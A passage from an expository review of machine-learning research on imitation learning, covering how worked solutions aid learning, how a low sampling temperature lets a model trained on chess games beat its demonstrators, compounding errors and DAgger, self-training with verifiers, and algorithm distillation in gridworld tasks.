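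The measure applies this idea to the wrong rule that is hardest to detect. Let h* be the true rule. Among all the rules h that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction ε of prompts, take the one whose output most often matches that of h*:

$$I(\varepsilon)=\min_{h}\left(-\log\Pr\left[h\text{ and }h^*\text{ agree on both trace and answer}\right]\right)$$

For a finite class, a sufficient number of traces is then the sum of the logarithm of the class size and a term for unlucky samples, divided by I(ε). With answers alone, the divisor is ε, so one trace replaces I(ε)/ε answers. In the example above, if no other rule is harder to detect, I is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and one trace replaces about 69 answers.

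The value of a trace varies a great deal from task to task. In simulations of small machines that read strings of ten symbols, with the sequence of internal states as the trace, theory predicted that a trace would be worth about 600 answers. Traces actually cut the number of examples needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, and most of the benefit came from the early part of the trace. For threshold rules that looked at the last eight tokens and ran for 16 steps, the predicted factor was 6 and the measured factor was about 5. A trace unrelated to how the rule finds its answer is worth no more than the answer alone.

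Traces can still help when the ratio is low, because the ratio accounts only for the number of examples, not computing time. For parity, a few dozen answers are already enough to determine the solution, and the main benefit of traces is that they let gradient descent find it.

### When worked solutions are rare

Training data from the internet contain many bare answers and few complete solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues reproduced this imbalance with parity. Each training sequence was a string of random bits followed either by the running parity up to the answer, with probability p, or by the answer alone. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, transformers trained by next-token prediction were still at chance after about ten million sequences. A brief RL stage that rewarded correct answers then brought them to 100% accuracy, as long as it did not start too early.

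The models soon learned to write the running parity correctly. They also learned how often it appears in the data, as the log-likelihood loss requires. When sampled, a model wrote a long, correct solution with probability p. Otherwise it guessed in one token and was right half the time. Its accuracy was therefore p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 0.25.

The accuracy at chance came from greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. A long solution begins by copying the first bit. A short one gives the parity, which matches the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the likeliest opening, with probability (1 + p)/2. Once the model has written it, the probability that it continues with a long solution is

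$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is greater than one half only if p is greater than 1/3. At p = 0.25 it is 0.4, so the model copies the first bit, stops, and is right half the time. In the experiments, the models also began to succeed when p was about 1/3.

RL overcomes this by raising the share of long solutions. The simplest algorithm in the study, STaR, is filtered self-training repeated in rounds. Every long solution passes the check but only half of the guesses do, so the odds of a long solution double each round. One round raises the share from p = 0.25 to 0.4, which is above the threshold. Starting from p = 0.01, crossing the threshold takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simple linear model learns parity this way in polynomial time, as long as long solutions are not exponentially rare.

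The paper presents this as the first theoretical separation between next-token prediction and the same training followed by RL. But the RL method in the theorem is STaR, which is grade 2, so the theorem separates grade 1 from grade 2. Two explicit RL algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, also succeeded in the experiments. On parity, the reward made the model use a skill it had already learned by imitation. A better mixture of data would have done the same, since next-token prediction solved the task by itself with p = 0.75.

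The pattern was similar when small models learned to multiply five-digit numbers. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, models trained by next-token prediction did not learn the long solutions in any of three runs, so RL had nothing to amplify. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, of which 5% had worked solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions for every problem. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that level and then beyond it. By the end, the model's solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining. The parity mechanism can explain the early gains but not the later ones.

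### Conditions on the data

The guarantees for learning from traces assume that a single rule produced every token, with no steps missing. Expert writing rarely meets this assumption. Hanneke and colleagues contrast reading a mathematician's polished proofs with watching the false starts and abandoned approaches that led to them. Textbooks and journals mostly contain polished proofs, but the theorems are about the full record. In the theory, false starts do no harm as long as the same rule produced them and every other token. Developers who get clean traces by checking many and throwing away the bad ones are using a grade 2 method.

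Most of the guarantees also assume that the rule belongs to the learner's class. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty describe a case that violates this assumption, in which the class contains a rule that gives every answer correctly but no rule that reproduces the traces. Training on traces then has no guarantee, while training on answers alone would still work. This could happen if an expert does a long calculation mentally and writes down only the result, because the model may be unable to do the same calculation in one step.

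Finally, the guarantees hold only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. A learner trained on the running parity of 50-bit strings has no guarantee for 100-bit strings, even though the rule for each step is the same. Only experiments can show whether it will work on the longer strings. The theorems also define error as disagreement with the rule that produced the data, so a learner with zero error would still repeat its demonstrator's mistakes.

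## When an imitator can do better than those it imitates

An imitator can do better than its demonstrators when many of them make different mistakes and it gives the answer most of them agree on. It may also do better if it, or some outside check, picks the best of its attempts. Both are harder on long tasks, because an imitator that is slightly unreliable at each step will seldom finish without an error.

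### The vote of a crowd

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. In their setting there are k experts, and expert i gives output y a probability f<sub>i</sub>(y|x) for the input x. A randomly chosen expert labels each training example. A model that minimises the log-likelihood loss perfectly then learns the average of the experts:

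$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

A model that samples from this average can't beat the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards.

Lowering the sampling temperature, τ, changes this. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting τ to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches 0, the model almost always picks the most likely output, which is the winner of a vote among the experts.

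Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a chess position. The other 60% might scatter evenly over six other moves, or they might all make the same mistake. The chance that the model plays the best move is then:

| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over six moves | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Transcendence requires the model to surpass every player, which is possible only if different players are right in different positions. In a single position, the players who found the best move did as well as the model. If the same 40% were right in every position, the vote would only match them.

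Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when always choosing the most likely output would beat the best expert. This condition holds for a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an output at random. Even if the expert picks at random nine times in ten, the right answer is still the most likely output. The condition also holds for a group of specialists, each of whom is right in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, if the test covers at least two areas. The specialist's answer is the most common one in each area, so the model beats every specialist on the test as a whole.

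The proofs assume unlimited data, a model that can fit any function, and experts who are all equally likely to label any given input. The last assumption fails on real data, since strong and weak chess players reach different positions. The proofs also don't cover mistakes that experts share, which a vote makes worse.

### Chess players below a rating limit

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. They trained each model only on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text gave the moves and the result, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the Stockfish engine, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

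At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass it. This is grade 1 evidence, since the ratings served only to exclude stronger players from the training data.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its winning chances by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well between blunders and blunder at different moments, so a vote removes most of the blunders.

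Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, whereas a player rated 1500 does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the data sets with higher rating limits. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because there were only three data sets and the measurement left out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

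The paper describes the effect as "just denoising of errors" and says it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is also far from expert level. The experiment shows that a crowd's data can contain better play than any of its members produce, but only where enough of them already choose the right move.

### How small errors add up

A vote improves one decision at a time, but over a long task an imitator also faces distribution shift, because its early decisions determine which situations it meets later. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

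Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ε<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the imitator acts differently from the demonstrator at step t, measured in the situations the demonstrator reaches, and let ε be the average of ε<sub>t</sub> over all steps.

1. Until its first departure, the imitator goes through the same situations as the demonstrator. The probability that the first departure comes at step t is therefore at most ε<sub>t</sub>.
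2. After a departure, the imitator may be somewhere the data never covered. In the worst case, step t and every later step cost 1 more than they would have cost the demonstrator. There are T − t + 1 such steps.
3. Adding up the possibilities gives the bound, where J is the expected total cost, π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the imitator's:

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

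If a model makes independent errors on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 200 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. The bound in this case is 400, more than the number of steps, so it doesn't rule out total failure by the imitator.

Some tasks are this unforgiving. In a running parity, one wrong flip makes every later value wrong until another wrong flip cancels it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for an example of this kind. With an error rate of 1% over 200 steps, the formula gives about 76 wrong values on average, compared with two if the model read the correct previous value at every step, as it does in training. When the model reads its own values instead, the final parity is right barely more than half the time. Written steps make each decision easier,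 but they add decisions that can go wrong.

The bound improves if errors are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only linearly with the length. With u = 3 and the figures above, the bound falls from 400 to 6. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. A demonstrator who never makes mistakes provides no data on how to recover from them, so ordinary imitation does not guarantee that this rate will be low.

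Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

If the loss meets certain technical conditions, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train one policy to drive in a racing game from a human's steering, and another to play Super Mario Bros. from the moves of a near-optimal planning program. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both games.

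DAgger falls just outside grade 1 because, although it needs no reward, it doesn't learn from a fixed set of data. It relies instead on an expert who is always available and can say how to continue from someone else's flawed, unfinished attempt. For a language model's written reasoning, the expert would have to read wrong turns and supply the best next line for each. Improvement sequences might be an easier substitute, but the mistakes in them are usually not the model's own, and a later section describes how training on corrections can fail for that reason.

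### Learning from whole runs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In practice that rate depends on how much the model has learned, and long demonstrations contain more to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses this to show that behaviour cloning can avoid any dependence on length if it uses the log-likelihood loss.

Minimising that loss amounts to estimating the probability of each whole run. It therefore controls the chance of a departure anywhere in a run, which is stronger than controlling the average number of departures in the demonstrator's situations. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies, has n demonstrations, and can earn a total reward between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

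$$\text{shortfall in expected reward}\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of R, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. The result depends on four conditions:

- The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates.
- The same parameters govern every step, as they do in a transformer, so that longer tasks do not need a larger set of candidates.
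- The total reward has a fixed range, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals the number of steps and the bound grows in proportion to it.
- The demonstrator is deterministic. With a random demonstrator, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. If reward also builds up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

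This is consistent with the 13% figure, because a model that makes an error on 1% of steps will still fail most of its 200-step runs. But under these conditions, enough demonstrations push the error rate per step lower on longer tasks, because each demonstration shows the same rule being applied more times. Li's theorem on traces, in the previous section, is independent of length in the same way.

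Foster and colleagues also proved that when steps share parameters, even a method that can query the expert cannot improve on this in general. DAgger's theoretical advantage applies to policies with separate parameters at each step. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall stayed the same or fell slightly as runs became longer. This is grade 3 evidence because the experts had learned by RL. Results on generating text were broadly similar but less clear.

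Ordinary text breaks several of the theorem's conditions, because it comes from many writers who could have chosen other words, and it often leaves out steps. Foster and colleagues expect that cloning can still be unstable in practice, and that querying an expert can still help, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. Their theorem removes one reason to think that imitation must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't show how to outperform the expert, since it measures success by how little worse the imitator does.

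### A model as its own judge

A single model can act as its own crowd by answering the same question many times. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses "sharpening", in which a model scores its own responses and is then trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. The paper's simplest algorithm is filtered self-training that keeps the highest-scoring of N responses to each prompt. In its theorems, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. This is a grade 2 method, although the score comes from the model itself.

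No new information enters the model this way. The gain is computational. A model can easily calculate how probable a given response is, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Greedy decoding often misses it, and is only guaranteed to find it if the model gives that response more than half of the total probability. Sharpening does the search during training, so that the model no longer needs it later. (Some sampling methods do the search at the time of use and leave the model unchanged.)

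The search can find only what the model already produces now and then. Write y*(x) for the most probable response to prompt x. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{P_\theta(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the model gives its best response one time in 20 on every prompt, C is 20, and 50 samples will include that response with probability 92%. If the model gives it one time in a million, C is a million, and 50 samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks at their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the best of N samples needs close to this minimum.

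RL on the same score doesn't remove the limit by itself, but it can if it deliberately explores, with a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses, and if the family of models has a simple enough structure. For a family described by d known features, exploration needs a number of samples that grows polynomially with d, while fine-tuning on the best of N can need exponentially many. This theorem also assumes that the best response is clearly more probable than the runner-up. Huang and colleagues call the example stylised, but it shows that exploration can give RL a real advantage over filtered imitation.

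In experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat greedy decoding for only some. Fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on responses chosen this way improved its accuracy over greedy decoding by about 19% in relative terms on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by about 2% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Huang and colleagues had selected combinations that looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

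A model's most probable response can also be a poor choice. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, choosing it favoured short answers, which left out the reasoning, and accuracy fell. The parity model of Tsilivis and colleagues shows why this can happen. With p = 0.25, it gives the long, correct solution a probability of 0.25 but each of the two possible guesses 0.375. Sharpening would therefore train it to guess and reduce its accuracy to chance, whereas filtering by the correct answer made it reliable.

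Gwern described the limits of self-training in a comment on harsimony's *Bootstrapping Language Models* (2022). A model might answer each question 20 times and retrain on the majority answer. This can strengthen abilities the model already has, but Gwern called it a trick that only works once. A model can't work out the grammatical gender of a French noun by thinking if its training never gave any hint of it.

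### When checking is easier than producing

A check can be much simpler than the work it checks. Casting out nines, for example, tests a multiplication by adding the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. For 983 this gives 2, and for 43 it gives 7. Their product is 14, which reduces to 5, so the right answer must also reduce to 5, as 42,269 does. The wrong drafts in the first section, 43,992 and 42,279, reduce to 9 and 6, so both fail. About one wrong number in nine will still pass, including 42,629, which has two digits swapped.

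In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference in difficulty explains why RL often beats direct training on the same data. They study human preferences between pairs of responses. Developers can train a model on the pairs directly, or they can train a reward model to predict the preferences and then use RL to raise the scores it gives the model's responses. The second method should not help, because neither the reward model nor the new samples add any preferences to the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies come from equivalent classes and training always finds the optimum.

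In practice they found a large difference. They trained models to summarise posts using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. One version used the human-labelled pairs directly. The other sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same pairs, and applied DPO to the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher across a range of data sizes. Nearly tripling the number of posts this version used barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples were making the optimisation easier.

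Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge than to write. Further training then has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple judge. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models of the writer's size.

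They also tried to make the advantage disappear, in two ways:

- They asked for summaries of only two words, which makes writing about as easy as judging. The reward model then added about one point at most.
- They scored summaries by how many words matched a reference summary, in order. A judge needs to know the reference to apply this score, and anyone who knows the reference can simply write it out. The reward model then added nothing, although further direct training still improved the score slightly.

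Both results are what the explanation predicts, though they come from one kind of task and fairly small models.

This explanation seems to leave room for imitation plus a verifier, because it attributes the gain to the judge and to a search for outputs that the judge approves of. Fine-tuning on approved outputs is also such a search. The winning method in the experiments was close to filtered self-training, except that it also learned from the worst sample, and the comparison does not show how much of the gain would remain without that. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would match RL if it could be restricted to policies that are best for simple judges, assuming the model can reach such policies. They know of no convenient way to impose that restriction without a reward model and RL. They also expect RL's advantage to grow on longer tasks that need planning, but they did not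 test this.

An imitator with a verifier is still limited by coverage and by the quality of the check. Suppose a model gets 10% of long multiplications right and one in nine of its wrong answers passes casting out nines. Half of the answers that pass are right, so one round of filtering and fine-tuning could raise accuracy from 10% to 50%. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, a second round will achieve nothing, because all its remaining mistakes pass the check. RL with the same check as its reward would not train the model to avoid these mistakes either.

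harsimony argued that the quality of the filter limits how much a model can improve through self-training. Gwern thought it more useful to ask where new information comes from. In Go, a program can play any position to the end and determine the winner, so it can keep generating new information through play, without a human expert or a separate filter. Checking multiplications with a calculator or running code against tests can also give a model information that was not in its data. A model that relies only on its own judgments has no such source of new information.

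## Training on the record of an agent learning, in games and gridworlds

An agent that learns a game by trial and error leaves a record of its attempts and the reward for each one. Play in the record goes from poor to good, so the record is an improvement sequence. Researchers have trained sequence models on such records in small artificial worlds, where they can score every attempt. They wanted to know whether a model would learn how to improve or learn only the good play at the end.

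### Asking for a high score

The Decision Transformer (2021), an earlier method, used the same kind of record but ignored the order of the attempts. It is a sequence model trained on play of mixed quality. Each step of the training data is labelled with the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode (*ACT*, 2023). The model learns to predict the action from the situation and the label. To get good play, the user sets the label to a high score, and the model predicts the action of a player who went on to earn that score. The labels make this a grade 2 method, or grade 3 if the recorded players were RL agents.

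The method works well in games without chance, because a series of moves that once earned a high score will earn it again. Where chance plays a part, a high score may have been luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, and a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. In 1,000 recorded episodes, half the players took the safe action and half gambled:

| Action | Episodes | Earned 10 | Earned 5 | Earned 0 | Average |
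|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | 1 |

If the user asks for 10, only the 50 lucky gambles match, so the model gambles every time and earns 1 on average. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved a general version of this. A model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a player reached it gives no information about how the chance events turned out. A score of 10 fails this test because a player who got it must have won the gamble. To fix this, they sort episodes into groups that carry no information about luck, and label each episode with its group's average score. In the example, every gamble would be labelled 1 and every safe action 5, so asking for the highest label would produce the safe action. On a similar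 gambling task where the best possible average was 1, a model trained with these labels scored 1.0, compared with −0.02 for one trained with ordinary return labels. On the puzzle game 2048, the normalised scores were 0.81 with their labels and 0.57 with return labels.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that conditioning on returns finds the best policy only under stronger assumptions than dynamic programming needs, including an environment with almost no randomness.

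### How algorithm distillation works

A Decision Transformer does not get better with practice. Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that this was because the sequences such models train on don't show an agent learning. Some models train only on data from experts that have finished learning. Others train on an agent's whole record, but the Atari version of the Decision Transformer processed only 10 to 17 moves at a time, in games that can last for thousands, and an agent learns hardly anything in so few moves.

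Their alternative, algorithm distillation, has three steps:

1. Choose many tasks of the same kind. Train a separate RL agent on each one from scratch, and save everything it observes, does and earns, from its first clumsy episode to its last. This record is called a learning history.
2. Train one transformer to predict the agents' actions, using stretches of history that cover several episodes.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, starting with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest ones drop out when the context is full.

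With h<sub>t−1</sub> as the history before step t, o<sub>t</sub> as the current observation and a<sub>t</sub> as the agent's action, the loss, added up over every history H in the training data D, is

$$\text{Loss}(\theta)=\sum_{H\in D}\;\sum_{t}\left[-\log P_\theta\left(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t\right)\right]$$

The training loss is the log-likelihood loss from the first section, applied only to actions. The input includes rewards, but the loss does not favour high rewards, and the user does not specify a target score.

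The hope is that the model can predict an agent's learning history well only by working out how skilled the agent is and how it will improve next. If it learns to do this, it will play a new task slightly better than the play already in its context. That better play is then added to the context, so the gains can build up over many episodes.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, worked out what a perfect student would do. Let x be the record so far and M a possible task. Then the student's probability of taking action a is

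$$P^*(a\mid x)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x)\,P_{\text{source}}(a\mid x,M)$$

The student infers from the record which task it probably faces, then acts as the source algorithm would in that task, so it copies that algorithm's mistakes as well as its successes.

How much the student needs to infer the task depends on how much of the record it is given. If x is the complete record, it contains everything the source learned from, so knowing the task wouldn't improve the prediction. But if x covers only the last few episodes, most of what the source has learned is stored in weights the student doesn't have access to, and the student has to infer it from the source's recent behaviour and rewards.

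### Dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot solve without exploring, because nothing it observes reveals the goal.

| Environment | What the agent must find | Possible tasks | Steps per episode | Learning histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | An invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid | 81 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 6,561 | 50 | 2,000 |
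| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, seen as images | Unlimited | 50 | 4,000 |

In the dark rooms, the agent observes only its own coordinates and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal square. Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 tasks because the key and the door can each be on any square. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of these tasks, so most of the test tasks were new.

In all three environments, the frozen transformer did poorly at first in a new task and improved over successive episodes. It reached nearly the best possible score in Key-to-Door. In both dark rooms it ended up matching RL², a method that trains a network with RL to adapt quickly to new tasks, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of RL².

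The same transformer failed in most settings when trained only on expert play, even with an equally long context. Experts go straight to the goal, so their records do not show what to do when the goal is unknown. The order and variety of the attempts therefore mattered, as advocates of improvement sequences would expect.

Improvement also depended on the length of the context and the number of training tasks. It first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not improve on new ones. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

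The student also improved in fewer episodes than its source did, partly because the source ran many copies of the agent at once and pooled their experience. Each saved history followed only one copy, which seemed to improve quickly because it also learned from what the others had found. In a test with a single copy, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each history, so improvement that had taken 2,000 episodes appeared to take 200. The student learned to improve at the faster rate, but the source agents reached a slightly higher final level.

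All of this is grade 3 evidence, because RL agents found every goal in the training data, and Laskin and colleagues first had to train thousands of these agents.

### A simpler explanation

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the students may not have learned an RL algorithm. Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal. Once the context contains a rewarded episode, the model can read the goal's position from it and return there. Until then, it can wander. A model that did only this would do well in every Dark Room task without any general method for learning from experience.

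The averaged learning curves do not rule this out. Suppose a wandering agent has a 10% chance of finding the goal in each episode and always returns to it afterwards. Each run jumps from failure to success in a single episode. But 65% of the runs will have jumped after 10 episodes and 88% after 20, so the average rises smoothly, as if each agent were gradually improving.

The post also explains why training on experts failed. In expert data every episode ends in a reward, so the model never learns to change its behaviour when it gets no reward. It probably picks some plausible goal and keeps returning to it. On this account, the learning histories helped because they contained failures, and their gradual improvement may have mattered less.

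The best evidence against the simple explanation comes from a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms that pay out at different unknown rates. The source algorithm was UCB, which adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for arms it has seldom tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. Laskin and colleagues used ten arms, and put the good payouts under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. The student did nearly as well as UCB after this reversal, while RL² and the model trained on experts did not adapt. The student had therefore learned to respond to the payouts, not just memorised which arms tend to be good, though the test was still the same kind of problem with the same ten arms. The post's author said that a model trained on Dark Room that could learn to collect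 keys and unlock boxes would be strong evidence of a general learning algorithm, but these experiments show no such transfer.

Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, tried a modest kind of transfer. They trained models on histories from two versions of a dark room in which the same actions could move the agent in different directions. They then tested the models in a room where one half followed the rules of one version and the other half followed the rules of the other. All the models did worse there than in a room with a single set of rules, even though their training data covered both sets.

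### Improvement sequences without a learner

If the histories help mainly because they show failures followed by successes, it should be possible to make them without running an RL agent. Zisman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. They replaced many of a single demonstrator's actions with random ones, then gradually reduced the share of random actions over each artificial history. The result looks like learning, although the demonstrator never learned anything. If the demonstrator is a person or a hand-written program, the method needs no RL. Noise was used in a similar way to train Vintix (2025), a single model for many environments. A 2026 survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable" and lists the noise method among several ways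 of reshaping it.

Zisman and colleagues also reported that a student could get about twice the reward of the best policy in its data, even when that policy was imperfect. But if the flaws in the examples are random noise, the student can surpass them by leaving the noise out, as the chess models of Zhang and colleagues did, without having to discover a strategy that the demonstrator lacked.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced learning histories with a purpose-built teacher. Their tasks have hazards as well as goals, and the agent has to keep its total harm within a set limit. Earlier students trained on the histories of a safe RL algorithm never achieved a return above zero in two simulated running tasks, and rarely reached the goal in a driving task. Kwon and colleagues point out that a student "can only learn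 the behavior its histories show", and those histories did not show how to search for a hidden goal while causing little harm.

The researchers' new teacher searches cautiously until it first finds a reward or incurs a cost, then switches to expert behaviour that fits the remaining budget. The teacher uses only information the student will also have, so the student can imitate its search. In Dark Room, the teacher is an ordinary program that follows the shortest known safe path. In the other tasks, RL-trained controllers carry out its decisions. When the training histories included many different budgets, students earned more reward at lower cost in two of the five environments. The researchers also added a correction, applied during use, that makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. It reduced average cost in all five environments but lowered the final return in four.

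*Generative Pretraining for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2022) builds improvement sequences another way, by sorting. Its method, BONET, starts from a fixed collection of designs with known scores, such as molecules or robot bodies. It arranges samples of them into sequences from low to high score and trains a transformer to continue the sequences. The aim is to generate a design better than any in the collection. On a standard set of design problems, BONET had the best average rank among the methods compared. This is grade 2 evidence because scores determine the order, but no agent had to learn anything to produce the data. The sequences also don't explain the improvements, so the model has to infer from the designs alone what makes one better than another.

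In *EVOLvE* (2024), Nie and colleagues also tried to teach language models to explore this way, by showing them examples of a bandit algorithm at work or fine-tuning them on its runs. On various tasks, smaller models given this help explored better than larger models without it. A bandit algorithm is convenient to imitate because a short formula determines each choice and the model can see all the information the formula uses.

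In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a model to predict the best action from a set of past interactions rather than an improving sequence. The model outperformed algorithm distillation in Ma and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiments, but training it requires the best actions, which nobody knows for a new problem.

### Longer histories and harder tasks

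The computation a transformer needs for attention grows with the square of the context length, which limits how long a history it can process. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) used Mamba, a network whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four simulated robot tasks tested, which included pushing an object to an unknown place and running at an unknown speed.

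More context helped in the harder tasks. In the running-speed task, only the model given the full history, with some episodes dropped, learned effectively, while performance with shorter contexts levelled off early. In the simplest task, a two-jointed arm reaching for a target, a shorter context was more efficient. The student did not exceed the source agents' final level in any task. It came close in the reaching task but fell short in the other three.

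Ma and colleagues compress old experience instead. When the context fills up, a second transformer condenses it into a small fixed number of memory vectors, which the main model reads alongside recent events. They tested this on a bandit problem in which a long run of meaningless steps interrupts the task after 50 choices. An ordinary student with a short context lost what it had learned and had to explore again. The student with compressed memory, trained on interruptions of 50 steps, matched UCB even when the interruption lasted 100 or 200. A student with a context long enough for the whole training sequence did much worse on these longer interruptions.

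So a model can learn what to remember and can use this skill over longer periods than it saw in training. This is a form of generalisation, although the task after the interruption is the same as before. In Key-to-Door, the new student earned more reward than the ordinary one, but Ma and colleagues note that the source algorithm's poor performance limited both.

### Using the same histories to learn values

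Algorithm distillation gives a good action and a bad one equal weight in the loss. Tarasov and colleagues tested whether this wastes information. They kept the transformer and the histories but trained with Q-learning, so the model estimates the future reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. It can combine the good parts of different attempts, even if no single attempt was good throughout. The loss now includes the reward, but the model still trains on fixed data rather than its own outputs, so this method falls between imitation and explicit RL.

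Across the dark-room datasets, the best version of Q-learning scored 28.8% higher on average than algorithm distillation. The score is the area under the learning curve over 100 test episodes, divided by the area for an expert. In XLand-MiniGrid, an environment with more varied rules, the Q-learning methods scored between 0.40 and 0.46, and algorithm distillation scored 0.22. Algorithm distillation was slightly ahead in some of the smallest datasets, where there was too little data to estimate values well. Given enough histories, it was also competitive when trained on only the last third of each, where most of the play was already good.

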